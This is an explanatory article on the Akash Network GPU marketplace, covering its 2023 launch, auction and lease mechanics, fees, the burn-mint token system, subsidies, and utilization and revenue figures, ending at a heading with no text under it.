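# The Akash Network GPU marketplace: its launch, auction, size and price claims

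## What Akash is and how its GPU market opened in August 2023

Akash Network is an online marketplace where computer owners, called providers, rent computing power to customers, called tenants. Overclock Labs created the network and does most of its development. The market runs on a blockchain, and anyone can join as a provider or a tenant. For its first years, Akash offered ordinary processors. On 31 August 2023 it added graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models. Small buyers had great trouble getting GPUs from large cloud companies at the time.

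### Chips, clouds and a blockchain

A GPU carries out many calculations at the same time. Chipmakers first developed GPUs for video games, but AI needs the same kind of parallel arithmetic in far larger amounts. *How is the global run on AI hardware affecting startups?* (Smith, 2023) reported that the biggest language models can use more than a million hours of GPU time. Training a model from scratch takes the most time. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, takes less. Inference, which means running a finished model, can sometimes need only one modest card.

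Nvidia, the dominant GPU maker, sells both data-center chips and consumer cards for gaming computers. Its data-center chips, such as the A100 and the newer H100, have the fast memory that large models need. Buyers who train models usually also want high-speed networking, so that many chips can work on one job. Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, put the price of a server with eight H100s at $300,000 to $380,000. Consumer cards, such as the RTX 3080 and 4090, are much cheaper and handle smaller models well enough.

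Most AI developers rent data-center chips instead of buying them. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, known as hyperscalers. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda specialize in GPUs. Each provider sets its own prices and decides whom to serve.

On Akash, a blockchain does the bookkeeping that such a company would do. A blockchain is a shared record that many separate computers keep in agreement, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. Akash's blockchain records the tenants' requests, the providers' price offers and the resulting rental contracts, and people who hold its token, AKT, vote on changes to the rules. The tenant's software runs on the provider's own servers, so the blockchain doesn't add computing power or improve the hardware. It provides a market that anyone can enter without a company's permission.

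### What Akash sold before 2023

Greg Osuri and Adam Bozanich founded Akash as an alternative to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, which together held 71% of the cloud market, according to Osuri in the 2020 announcement *Announcing Akash Mainnet Live and BitMax IEO*. The network launched its first "mainnet" (the live version of a blockchain, as opposed to a test version) that year. There was nothing to rent on it yet, but holders of the network's token, AKT, could vote and could pledge their tokens in support of the 64 validators, the computers that keep the blockchain's record.

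The marketplace opened with Mainnet 2 in March 2021. Ruiz's *End of Summer Update* reported that active deployments, meaning jobs running on providers' machines, rose from 150 to 465 that summer, against a target of 10,000 by the end of the year. Many of the early customers came from crypto. The exchange Osmosis hosted its application on Akash, and miners of a small cryptocurrency, PKT, could run their software there. Other people hosted WordPress sites and Minecraft servers. None of this needed a GPU, and until August 2023 the network sold only general computing and storage, according to The Block's *Akash Network adds Nvidia GPUs to its decentralized compute market* (2023).

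### The shortage of 2023

By then, the boom that followed ChatGPT had made AI chips scarce. Pascal, who had talked to executives at cloud companies, wrote in August 2023 that a firm looking for hundreds or thousands of H100s would find Azure and Google Cloud effectively out of capacity and AWS close to it. He guessed that total demand was about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion, but warned that he had counted some chips twice. Supply could not grow quickly because TSMC in Taiwan made every H100, its packaging lines were the bottleneck, and by one estimate a chip took six months from the start of production to sale. Some companies also ordered GPUs before they needed them because they feared finding none later.

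The chip shortage hurt small buyers, and so did the way the industry rationed chips. Nvidia raised prices somewhat, but mostly it gave each cloud company an allocation, and according to Pascal it preferred clouds with well-known end customers. This gave the clouds good reason to put their biggest customers first. In the Akash blog post *Building the Supercloud for AI*, Horn complained that the clouds kept the best GPUs for clients who signed expensive contracts for reserved capacity.

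Horn was promoting a competitor, but Amazon described much the same problem. In a press release that October, Amazon (2023) acknowledged that customers with fluctuating needs might struggle to get clusters of GPUs, or might commit to large amounts for long periods and then leave them idle. It was introducing short reservations to address this. Osuri overstated the shortage that autumn when he said, in Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "do not have A100s or H100s". Pascal estimated that Google alone had about 25,000 H100s. Osuri also complained, more fairly, that a newcomer could not get one on demand.

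Some startups made do with chips they already had. At Docugami, two scientists used old video-gaming chips, according to *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*, a New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald. Akash was counting on this kind of improvisation, since it planned to list gaming cards alongside data-center chips.

### From the testnet to a working market

Before opening the GPU market, Overclock Labs ran a three-week public trial on a test version of the network, with more than $100,000 in rewards. Participants could set up GPU providers, deploy AI models, write the configuration files that describe a job, or measure the speed of their chips. The rewards covered 16 Nvidia GPU models, ranging from the H100 and A100 to older server chips and 30- and 40-series gaming cards. Horn reported in *Testing the First AI Supercloud* that the gaming cards did well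 with small language models such as Falcon-7B.

More than 1,300 people signed up for the testnet, and Akash and the press repeated that number at the launch. But Horn also recorded that only 105 blockchain addresses ever requested a GPU and that the testnet never hosted more than 80 GPUs at once. Those addresses made 3,108 requests, and 2,463 of them (79%) led to a lease, the rental contract between tenant and provider. This is decent evidence that the software worked but weak evidence of demand, because participants earned rewards for taking part.

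The Mainnet 6 upgrade brought GPUs to the live network. AKT holders voted on it from 23 to 30 August 2023 and approved it with 98.83% in favour, according to the voting record in Akash Network's *v0.24.0* (2023). The upgrade went live on 31 August, as CoinChapter reported. Akash Network's archived proposal, *GPU Marketplace*, lists 29 August as the completion date, but the vote was still open that day.

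Mainnet 6 had three main parts:

- Providers could offer GPUs. Support and testing covered Nvidia's chips first, with AMD's to follow.
- Tenants could pay in USDC, a "stablecoin" whose issuer keeps it at the value of one US dollar. AKT was a poor unit for a long rental: it traded at about $0.90 just after the launch, against a peak of $8.08 in April 2021.
- The network began to keep a share of each lease payment, the take rate. Akash Network announced 4% for payments in AKT and 20% for payments in USDC, although the upgrade text that token holders approved set the AKT rate at 2%.

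The launch publicity's list of H100s, A100s and gaming cards described the testnet, not the live market. The best early count for the live market, from the crypto research firm Messari as reported by CoinChapter, is about 130 GPUs within days of the launch. Foundry, which runs the world's largest bitcoin-mining pool, had supplied 48 of them, all A100s, and planned to add 16 H100s. CoinChapter gave no breakdown of the other 82 chips.

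Foundry partly fit a story Akash often told, in which former crypto miners turn their idle equipment over to AI. Foundry converted data centers it had used mainly for mining, but it also added GPU capacity for AI work, so its A100s were not necessarily left over from mining.

Sources disagree on when Akash began supporting AMD cards. Horn's *a/acc*, Akash's review of the year, places it in late 2023, while Murty's *NextGen AMD GPU support* (2024) places it in 2024. Murty added that support might since have broken, because Akash's software was no longer labelling AMD cards correctly. Nanos, Nishball and Patel requested AMD cards for *Akash Network*, a later review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, but no provider made an offer. They received no offers for Nvidia gaming cards either, so problems with AMD support may not have been the cause.

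### The student and the startup

*The AI boom's chip shortage has an unlikely hero* (Albergotti, 2023), an October 2023 article on the news site Semafor, describes an early user named Ishan Dhanani. Dhanani, a graduate student in computer science at Columbia University, wanted to fine-tune Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for others to build on. AWS had no GPUs for him, the smaller providers he tried were always sold out, and getting time through Columbia was difficult. On Akash he rented an A100 for $1.10 an hour and finished in about seven hours, so the job cost less than $8. He and two friends then started a company, Agora Labs, to help others book GPUs the same way.

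Albergotti explained the low cost partly by comparing Akash to an Airbnb or Uber that takes no commission. Mainnet 6 introduced take rates at the end of August, so the no-commission claim was out of date by October.

The other user was Thumper AI, a startup that was building a tool for artists to make AI models from their own work. Its chief executive, Logan Cerkovnik, said AWS would not give him as many GPUs as he needed. He also looked at smaller companies, but he found Akash quicker than data-center providers, which involved salespeople, price negotiations and vetting. Thumper was not an ordinary paying customer, because Akash asked its token holders for $48,000 from a common fund to train an image generator with the startup. They agreed in October 2023, with 74% in favour and almost all the rest abstaining, according to Akash Network's *Akash & Thumper* (2023). Akash wanted the model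 as a showcase. Its *Foundation Model Training* (2023) argued that the lack of any large model trained on a decentralized network made it hard to win users' confidence.

The partners finished the model, AT-1, and released it for anyone to download. Murty and Cerkovnik describe the project in *Foundation AI Model Training on Akash*. They had planned to retrain Stable Diffusion, a well-known open image generator, using only pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. They switched to a newer design, Pixart-Alpha, got patchy images, and switched again to a variant of it. The training cluster had 32 A100s, all from one provider, Europlots, and Foundry lent 16 older chips for fine-tuning. Akash Network's *Q4 2023 Recap* reported a budget of 24,000 A100 hours, about a month's work for 32 chips.

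AT-1's pictures did not match those of Stable Diffusion or Pixart-Alpha, according to its documentation, *akash-thumper-v1 (AT1) Model*. Murty and Cerkovnik saw no workable way to improve it using only Creative Commons images, and Thumper gave up on models trained that way. They blamed the data, not Akash, which is plausible because people release fewer photographs than other images under these licences and the model leaned heavily towards paintings. But both teams had an interest in showing that the marketplace was not at fault, and their own notes list difficulties with it. They could not reattach storage to a restarted job, so they had to keep one cluster running for a long time, and they needed the provider's help with a basic memory setting. Thumper's existing fine-tuning service was still running on a conventional cloud when they wrote.

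The experiment shows that a tenant could find a cluster of 32 A100 data-center chips on Akash and train a model on it. The chips all came from a single provider, so the experiment provides less evidence about training across scattered machines.

Albergotti also reported that some people think it is dangerous to let anyone train AI models, because the models could act maliciously, violate copyright or escape human control. Overclock Labs disagrees, and Horn argued that open access to powerful computing ultimately benefits all of society.

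### Whether it was the first

CoinChapter called Mainnet 6 the start of the world's first decentralized GPU marketplace. Akash's own wording was usually narrower. Horn wrote of the "first open-source marketplace for high-density GPUs", and in the Thumper proposal Akash Network called itself the first decentralized network with GPUs "capable of general-purpose computing". The qualifiers matter because people had already been renting GPUs from strangers for years.

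Vast.ai, the clearest case, is a company whose website lets owners of GPUs, from hobbyists to data centers, rent out their machines. It was in business well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Observer's *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024) described an established trade in which rental firms worked with data centers and GPU owners around the world. If "decentralized" means only that the hardware belongs to many independent owners, Vast.ai had a decentralized marketplace before Akash did. Akash's claim holds only if the word also rules out control by a single company, such as Vast.ai, that runs the matching and payments and can turn providers away.

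That still leaves older blockchain projects. Golem has let people rent out spare computing power for its own token since 2018, starting with computer graphics rendering. Render, which The Block named among Akash's rivals at the launch, also developed around graphics work. Osuri acknowledged in 2020 that Akash had learned from earlier decentralized clouds, which he thought had failed because they were hard to use and had limited uses. So the claim also needs the condition that tenants can run almost any software on the GPUs they rent. With both conditions it is credible, though only Akash's own statements directly support it.

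Even in this sense, the new market was only partly decentralized. Overclock Labs did most of the development, and one company, Foundry, supplied more than a third of the GPUs on offer in the first days.

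## How a GPU is leased: orders, bids, leases and payment

On Akash, a tenant describes a job and providers then offer prices for running it, whereas most clouds publish a price list from which the customer picks a machine. Akash calls the description a deployment, the resulting request on the market an order, and each provider's price offer a bid. The lease begins when the tenant accepts a bid.

### One lease from start to finish

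The tenant begins with a deployment file, a short text file that lists the hardware the job needs, including the GPU model. The tenant can also use the file to limit bidding to providers that are in a particular region, offer storage that survives a restart, or have an auditor's approval. The file also sets a maximum price, and each provider then names its own. Akash Network describes this as the tenant setting the price.

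When the tenant submits the file with a deposit, the blockchain publishes the order. Each provider runs software that watches for orders, checks whether its machines can meet them and bids automatically. Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*.

Providers also put down a deposit with every bid, which discourages them from flooding the market with offers. They get it back whether or not they win. One Akash page lists a minimum deposit of 0.5 AKT, while Akash Network's *Provider Overview* gives 5 AKT. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, reported an AKT price of $0.61 in early November, which makes the deposit about $0.31 or $3.05, too little to keep a serious provider out.

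The tenant compares the bids and accepts one, and the blockchain confirms the lease about six seconds later. The tenant then sends a manifest directly to the provider over an encrypted connection. The manifest contains the full instructions for running the software and any passwords it needs. The blockchain stores only a short digital fingerprint of the manifest, so other people on the network can't read it, but the provider can.

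Tenants pay by the block, the batch of new entries that the blockchain adds about every six seconds. If the winning bid is $1.50 an hour, the tenant pays $0.0025 for each of the hour's 600 blocks, and a seven-hour job takes 4,200 blocks and costs $10.50. The tenant's deposit sits in an escrow account, and the system tracks how much the provider has earned, which the provider can withdraw at any time. This avoids burdening the blockchain with 4,200 separate payments.

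Tenants are better off calculating monthly costs themselves, because the table of sample bids in *Providers & Leases* understates them by a factor of 400, according to the page's own formula. A bid listed at $9.18 a month would cost $3,672.

A lease has no fixed term. The tenant or the provider can close it at any time, and the tenant gets back whatever remains in escrow when the deployment closes. If the escrow runs out, the job stops, and the tenant must create a new deployment to restart it. Anyone training a model for weeks risks losing the provider partway through, so they would need to save the work regularly and find another provider if that happened. Each lease now includes a record of why it ended, which Akash Network expects will help tenants judge a provider's reputation.

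### An auction that the lowest bid need not win

Akash calls its market a reverse auction because providers compete on price for a tenant's order. The tenant may accept any bid, not just the lowest, and pays the price in that bid, much like someone choosing among builders' quotes. *Providers & Leases* advises tenants not to take the cheapest bid every time, and treats a suspiciously low price or a lack of history as a warning sign.

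Tenants who worry about reliability can restrict an order to audited providers. Anyone on the network can vouch for a provider by recording an entry on the blockchain, so the label is only as reliable as the auditor. Providers themselves report other details, such as location, service tier and promised uptime. In their SemiAnalysis review, Nanos and colleagues listed security attestation (formal evidence that security meets a standard) among the critical issues that Akash had to fix to earn a better rating.

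Each bid on Akash is recorded on the blockchain with its price, so a rival provider could in principle read it before bidding. This means the auction is not sealed-bid, where offers are hidden from rival bidders. Akash Network does not discuss this, but it follows from the format of the record. It probably makes little difference to most orders, because providers' software usually calculates bids from the provider's own price list.

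Akash Network's *Provider Bid Customization* explains how providers price their bids. The provider fills in a table of target prices for processors, memory, storage and each model of GPU, and a script uses it to price the order within five seconds. The sample table lists an A100 at $120 a month, or about $0.17 an hour, but only to illustrate the format. Ishan Dhanani, the Columbia student, paid $1.10 an hour for an A100 in 2023.

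A provider that doesn't change its price table offers the same dollar price for the same job every time. Providers then compete mostly by revising their tables, and an individual auction may add little competition. Anyone can place an order, but no provider has to accept it. Providers can bid only for tenants on an approved list, and they can also write scripts that react to demand.

How far the auction lowers prices depends on how many providers have the right chip free. The winner receives what it bid, so each provider does best by bidding as high as it can without losing the order. If ten providers each have an idle A100, that bid will probably be close to cost. If just one does, only the tenant's maximum price and the prices on other clouds limit its bid.

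Each extra requirement in the deployment file also reduces the number of providers that can bid. A larger job does too, because Akash fills each group of resources from a single provider. Only providers with 32 free A100s could bid on Thumper's cluster of 32. If no provider has the requested chip, the order gets no bids, as Nanos and colleagues found after hours of waiting.

### What the network kept from each payment

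Until March 2026 the network took a share of each lease payment. The rates announced at the launch were 4% for tenants paying in AKT and 20% for those paying in USDC, or $0.42 and $2.10 on the $10.50 lease. In the upgrade text that token holders approved, the AKT rate was 2%, which would be $0.21 on the same lease.

In its launch announcement, Akash Network said that the rates applied to each lease but did not say who would bear them. Other documents suggest that the provider did. In its earlier plan for the token's economics, Akash Network proposed a tax on the hosting fees that tenants pay providers. *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the Akash Network design that later abolished the fee, stated that no take rate would apply to providers' payout. If so, the tenant in the example paid $10.50 and the provider received $10.08 or $8.40.

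Providers could still pass the fee on to tenants by bidding higher. To receive $10.50 after a 20% fee, a provider had to bid about $13.13, or $1.88 an hour. So a tenant paying in USDC may have covered part of the fee, even if the network deducted it from the provider's payment.

The launch rates may not have lasted until 2026. Proposal 267, in Polkachu's *Reduce Take Rate for uAKT and axlUSDC denoms*, would cut them to 1% for AKT and 2% for a version of USDC brought over from another blockchain. At those rates, the network would keep about $0.11 of the $10.50 if the lease were paid in AKT, or $0.21 if it were paid in that version of USDC. Polkachu's copy doesn't include a date or the result of the vote, so the fee on a typical lease in 2025 is uncertain.

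### From AKT to dollar credits

Tenants could originally pay only in AKT. From 2023 they could also pay in USDC, which spared them AKT's price swings but created a problem for people who held AKT, because tenants no longer needed to buy it. Akash Network says USDC payments significantly increased revenue but weakened demand for AKT. One draft remedy, Akash Network's *Buy Back and Burn AKT*, proposed using the fee on USDC payments to buy AKT and then destroying part of it.

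The network adopted the burn-mint system on 23 March 2026. Tenants still see prices in dollars, but every payment now passes through AKT. A second token, ACT, links the two. It is a credit worth about one dollar that tenants can spend only on leases and cannot sell or send to anyone else. They can convert unused ACT into AKT at the current price.

Here is the $10.50 lease under the new system, starting from an AKT price of $1.14, which Akash uses in its own examples:

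1. The tenant pays $10.50 by card, and Akash's website spends it on 9.21 AKT on the open market. A tenant who already owns AKT can use that instead.
2. The system takes the 9.21 AKT out of circulation and creates 10.50 ACT for the tenant.
3. The lease uses up the ACT as the job runs.
4. The system destroys the spent ACT and issues $10.50 worth of AKT to the provider, at the AKT price on that day.

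If AKT has risen to $1.50 by the last step, the provider gets 7.00 AKT, and 2.21 AKT stay out of circulation permanently. If it has fallen to $0.90, the provider gets 11.67 AKT, and the supply grows by 2.46 AKT. In general, each dollar of spending removes 1/P₁ AKT and later returns 1/P₂ AKT, where P₁ is the price when the tenant buys the credit and P₂ is the price at payout. The supply shrinks only if P₂ is higher than P₁.

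Akash's publicity overstates this effect. Javed (2026), in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash*, wrote that every dollar spent on the network creates "permanent supply reduction". That is false under the system's formula whenever AKT's price falls between purchase and payout. "Burn" is also imprecise, because the AKT goes into a vault and the system later uses it to pay providers.

Akash's documents also differ on how providers are paid. In the original design, the system pays them directly in AKT. Akash Network's *BME Testnet Overview* describes providers receiving ACT and converting it to AKT themselves, and *Providers & Leases* also describes payment in ACT. The second version is probably the one in use. It lets providers hold dollar credits until they want the money, but they cannot pay an electricity bill in ACT. They have to convert the credits to AKT and then sell the AKT,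 which exposes them to price changes between the two steps. Under the old system, they could have kept the USDC.

A sharp fall in AKT could also interrupt payments. The vault holds AKT but its obligations are in dollars, so the system constantly checks the ratio of the vault's value to the value of the ACT that users still hold. It issues a warning if the ratio falls below 0.95. Below 0.90, it stops creating ACT but continues to pay providers. If the ratio starts at 1, a drop of just over 10% in the price of AKT is enough to stop the creation of ACT.

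Falls of that size do happen. AKT lost 12.1% in the week before 3 November 2026, according to Daodu. A reserve in the vault can absorb some of the loss, and the design lets tenants pay directly in AKT during a halt. In public testing in early 2026, the system skipped the warning and went straight to a halt. The developers fixed the fault before the launch, according to Javed.

The burn-mint system also abolished the take rate. The design instead sets an initial spread of 0.25% on the creation of ACT, or less than three cents on $10.50, and the spread goes into the vault as a buffer. Semafor's description of a market without commission therefore fits Akash much better now than it did in 2023.

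Token holders help to cover the network's development costs. In the proposal reproduced in Polkachu's *Core Engineering Q4 2025 / Q1 2026 Funding Proposal Part I*, Overclock Labs asked for $405,345 from the common fund as the first of two payments for building the new system and related software.

### The planned move to Solana

Akash runs its own blockchain, with about 100 validators. Osuri had been considering moving to another one for some time, and had told users that Solana, a large general-purpose blockchain, was a "strong contender", as The Block reported. Akash announced the move to Solana on 2 November 2026 in *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2026).

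Daodu reported that the vote on moving to Solana, which passed with 97.3% in favour, covered only the AKT token, and that moving the marketplace needs a separate proposal and has no timetable. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026), by contrast, reports that token holders approved moving the whole marketplace over 24 months. Daodu's account is more reliable on this point because it sets out the proposal's terms, whereas Basis Desk's article is an AI-generated summary of the press release. The 24 months may be Akash's target for the full move.

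For now, the change mainly affects people who hold AKT. They can exchange each token for a new one on Solana through a portal that will stay open for two years, but the portal can't convert them back. Until the marketplace moves too, tenants who plan to pay for leases with AKT may do better to keep some of it on the old blockchain.

Moving the marketplace would take longer. The plan includes a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more providers, followed by a 14-day rehearsal. Providers would presumably have to update their software to find orders and collect payment on Solana, and tenants who pay in crypto would need a Solana wallet. Tenants who pay by card might notice little change, since their jobs would still run on the same providers' machines.

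Akash expects the entire marketplace to cost 0.075 SOL a day in Solana fees, about $7 at SOL's early November price, and it would no longer have to pay its own validators. These savings would go to the network first. GPU prices would not automatically fall, because providers would still set them.

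## How large the market is: providers, chips, utilization and revenue

Akash's GPU market grew quickly in 2024, peaked in 2025 and then shrank by more than half. indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) quotes data from Akash's own software showing that, on 23 June 2026, 61 providers were offering 249 GPUs and tenants were leasing 119 of them. Tenants spent $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $3.15 million in all of 2025. Subsidies that Akash's common fund paid to providers of data-center chips strongly influenced both the growth and the decline.

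### Who publishes the figures

Akash's blockchain records its leases and payments, so anyone could in principle add them up. But most published totals come from Akash itself or from two firms that have worked with it, Messari and Blockworks.

Akash's token holders voted in August 2025 to pay Blockworks, a crypto media and research company, $95,000 for a public dashboard and a year of upkeep. The vote was closer than most on Akash, with 71% in favour and 18% against. Blockworks' pitch, *Akash Data-Dashboard* (2025), presented the company as an independent third party but also promised a dashboard that "gives Akash control over how its growth and economics are presented", which is hard to reconcile with independence.

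Messari's relationship with Akash is less clear. In thatguy1466's *Reflexivity Research Proposal*, another research firm offered Akash four quarterly reviews for $70,000. A participant in the discussion replied that Messari's report "is what Akash has worked with in the past". The reply suggests a business arrangement but doesn't show who paid or how much. Messari's figures for early 2026 are unflattering to Akash, which is some reason to trust them.

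Analysts can count leased GPUs but can't tell how many are doing AI work, because only the provider can see what a tenant is running.

### Providers and chips

The best recent figures are Messari's quarterly averages, which TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* summarized in May 2026. Earlier figures come from the launch count that CoinChapter took from Messari and an archived copy of the live counter on Akash Network's website. The provider totals cover the whole market, including ordinary processors.

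| Date | Providers | GPUs on offer | GPUs leased | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | not given | 130 | not given | Messari, via CoinChapter |
| November 2024 | 73 | 645 | 427 | Akash Network |
| Q4 2025, average | 63 | about 786 | about 197 | Messari, via TokenPost |
| Q1 2026, average | 58 | 334 | 84 | Messari, via TokenPost |
| 23 June 2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 | Akash, via indiebuidl |

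The GPU figures for late 2025 are derived from Messari's report that capacity fell 57.5% to 334 GPUs in the next quarter, while leased GPUs fell 57.4% to 84. Single-day counts and quarterly averages aren't strictly comparable, but the decline is too large for the difference to matter much. The crypto site AMBCrypto (2026) reported 217 "available" GPUs around May, which may mean only the idle ones.

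These counts are hard to reconcile with the "1,000+ GPUs" that Javed listed among Akash's milestones in *2025 Year in Review*. The market may have passed 1,000 for a time in mid-2025, but the number is more likely cumulative. In *PIP3.5*, a funding request from early 2026, Overclock Labs wrote that its subsidy programs had brought in more than 1,100 high-end GPUs "to date", and many of the contracts for them were about to end.

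Some crypto sites publish much larger numbers. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* (2026) put the number of active providers at 200 to 300, at least three times as many as Akash's own data showed in June.

### What the subsidies bought

The first subsidy round began in February 2024. Akash's common fund agreed to pay professional providers for a set number of GPUs, usually for a year. Tenants leased those GPUs through the marketplace, and Overclock Labs returned the revenue to the fund after deducting expenses. The fund therefore bore most of the risk that the chips would sit idle.

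The proposals for the later provider incentive rounds include the best breakdown of Akash's hardware by model. Overclock Labs' *Akash Network Provider Incentives Pilot 02* (2024) lists the hardware paid for in the first round, and Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* (2025) does the same for the second.

| GPU model | First round | Second round | Renewals, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 0 | 88 | 64 |
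| H100 | 136 | 456 | 24 |
| A100 | 64 | 160 | 32 |
| RTX 4090 | 56 | 104 | 0 |
| RTX A6000 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| V100 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 328 | 808 | 120 |
| Committed cost | $5.1 million | $10.3 million | $1.7 million |

The first two rounds committed $15.4 million, about three times what tenants had spent on Akash in total by March 2026. The final cost may have been lower. Javed wrote in *Q4 2025 Report* that 3,370,484 AKT of unused incentive money went back to the common fund during 2025. However, the fund had also set aside extra AKT in case the token's price fell, so the whole refund should not be subtracted from the $15.4 million.

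Akash Network acknowledged in its *Proposal to increase Community Pool Tax* (2025) that the subsidies had "in large part" fueled its growth. The first round's 300-odd GPUs came from only six companies, so the supply was more concentrated than the number of providers suggests.

When the contracts began to expire, Overclock Labs warned that GPUs would leave the network unless the fund renewed them. Its proposal asked for enough money to keep 120 GPUs, and NodeStake lists it as passed. Average capacity fell by about 450 GPUs in the same quarter. Expired contracts are probably the main reason, although Messari didn't break the decline down by provider.

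In September 2025, token holders approved a third round to add newer chips: 32 B200s, 24 RTX Pro 6000s and 24 RTX 5090s. Overclock Labs dropped the B200s because they were scarce and expensive, and used the money meant for them to help pay for the renewals. It took only eight of the 5090s because demand was weak. If all the renewed and newer chips were online in June 2026, the fund was paying for 152 of the 249 GPUs on the market, or 61%.

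By 25 November 2026, Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* listed going rates for H100s, A100s and many workstation and gaming cards, some of them about a decade old. B200s, B300s and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips were available only on request. The price table omitted the H200, although the page recommended it for some AI work.

### Home computers and a giant purchase

Akash has two plans for increasing supply. Homenode would add gaming cards in people's homes, and Starcluster would have Akash own data-center hardware itself.

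Homenode opened for early access on 25 February 2026, according to Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* (2026). It is for inference, not training, and accepts the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and one workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada. In *Q1 2026 Report*, Javed (2026) argued that scattered home machines would keep running if an attack or power failure took out a data center. This may make the network as a whole more resilient, but a single home computer is much less dependable. For its second subsidy round, Overclock Labs required community providers to have backup power and cooling, and no more than 22 hours of downtime a year, a standard few homes could meet. Javed doesn't report how many home cards had joined.

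The plan is to buy 7,200 Nvidia GB200 data-center chips, enough to fill 100 racks and about 29 times the number of GPUs on Akash in June 2026. DEXTools still described the purchase as planned in 2026, but Akash's own actions suggest it is a long way off. The third subsidy round was supposed to test demand before Akash bought any hardware, and Overclock Labs cancelled the 32 B200s in that round because of their price and availability.

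### What happened when outsiders tried to rent

A GPU listed on Akash may not be available to rent. For ClusterMAX 2.0, SemiAnalysis's ratings of GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues tried to rent a single H200 on Akash but could not get one, or an H100. They also tried to rent an RTX 4090, but gave up after a few hours without a bid. They rated Akash "Underperforming" and called it "basically not ready for any workloads", but thought fixes could raise the rating quickly.

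The review carries no date. Its "supposed 64 active providers" fits late 2025, when Messari's average was 63.

The result is surprising because, between December 2024 and November 2025, tenants were using on average only 56% to 62% of the H100s, H200s, A100s and 4090s in the second subsidy round, so some should often have been free. The reviewers may have come at a busy time, since Overclock Labs reported peaks above 95%, or after some of the contracts had ended. Providers may also have had idle chips but not bid. One failed attempt can't show how often this happens, and "any workloads" overstates the problem for a network with hundreds of active leases. Still, the reviewers did what an ordinary new customer would do and found nothing to rent.

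### Three claims about utilization

Utilization here means the share of GPUs on offer that are leased. Akash's founder put it at about 70% in 2025, Akash's annual review gave 60%, and Messari reported 33.7% for the first quarter of 2026. These figures cover different periods and probably different sets of chips.

The 70% utilization figure appears in the abstract of Osuri's 2025 conference talk, *Distributed Computing Architectures as a Solution to AI's Energy Crisis*, and in Lim's *Akash Network Founder Unveils Plan to Scale GPU Supply* (2025). It was reasonable for the start of that year, since Akash's counter showed 427 of 645 GPUs (66%) leased in November 2024.

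The 60% utilization figure is an average for 2025. It is close to the rate for the subsidized chips, since weighting Overclock Labs' usage rates by the number of each model in the second round gives 59%. Based on Messari's figures, tenants appear to have been leasing only about a quarter of the GPUs on offer at the end of the year, so the 60% average is a poor guide to the whole market at that point.

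Messari's figure of 33.7% GPU utilization for the first quarter of 2026 also doesn't match its own averages. It reports 84 leased GPUs out of 334, which is 25% by the standard definition of leased capacity divided by total capacity. The cause of the discrepancy is uncertain. Messari may have divided the leased GPUs by the idle ones: 84 divided by 250 is 33.6%, and the same method reproduces its 26.1% for CPUs. But its percentages for memory and storage fit the standard definition. Messari may instead have averaged daily percentages, which can give a different result when capacity changes a lot during a quarter.

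Subsidized chips got much more business than the rest. In mid-2026 Overclock Labs reported that tenants had used 58.9% of the renewed GPUs in February and 72.1% in May, according to Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026). If all 120 were running in February, tenants were leasing about 71 of them. The entire network averaged 84 leased GPUs that quarter, so there can't have been much business left for other providers.

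By 23 June tenants were leasing 119 of 249 GPUs, or 48%. Utilization had risen partly because demand recovered, with about 40% more GPUs leased than the first-quarter average, and partly because supply shrank.

### Revenue

Lease revenue is what tenants pay, including payments funded by Akash itself. The annual figures below are from Javed's review of 2025, and the quarterly figures are from Messari, as reported by TokenPost.

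| Period | Lease revenue | Average per day | New leases | Revenue per new lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,384,554 | $3,783 | 123,342 | $11.23 |
| 2025 | $3,154,814 | $8,643 | 126,025 | $25.03 |
| Q4 2025 | $460,510 | $5,006 | about 34,260 | about $13.44 |
| Q1 2026 | $253,250 | $2,814 | 43,540 | $5.82 |

By Overclock Labs' count, revenue rose from about $1,200 a day in February 2024 to $7,400 on 29 October. The highest daily figure, above $13,000, came in February 2025. That month, Lim reported annual revenue of $4.3 million, a projection from the pace at the time. The actual total for 2025 was 27% lower. Fourth-quarter revenue was about half the average of the previous three quarters.

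In the first quarter of 2026, new leases rose by 27% while revenue fell by 45%. Tenants were probably running smaller or shorter jobs, as TokenPost suggested. Free trials may have contributed. In September 2025, Akash raised its trial credit from $10 to $100 and began closing trial deployments after 24 hours, so new users had to take out another lease to continue.

Some of the revenue also came from Overclock Labs, the company that develops Akash. According to *Akash Support Services* (lechenghiskhan, 2025), Overclock Labs paid $153,066 for the use of AkashChat, Akash's free chatbot, in the third quarter of 2025 and expected to pay more than $100,000 a month in the fourth. If that forecast was right and all the money went to Akash leases, AkashChat accounted for about two-thirds of the fourth quarter's revenue.

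Revenue appears to have recovered in the spring. Overclock Labs reported a daily average of $4,950 in May 2026, up from $2,297 in February, and projected $7,500 for June. The proposal calls this "network" revenue but introduces it as a measure of the subsidized GPUs, so it may not cover the whole market. Overclock Labs was also asking at the time to keep 10% to 30% of the revenue from those GPUs. The proposal commits to quarterly revenue reports from the third quarter of 2026.

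### Two figures that mislead

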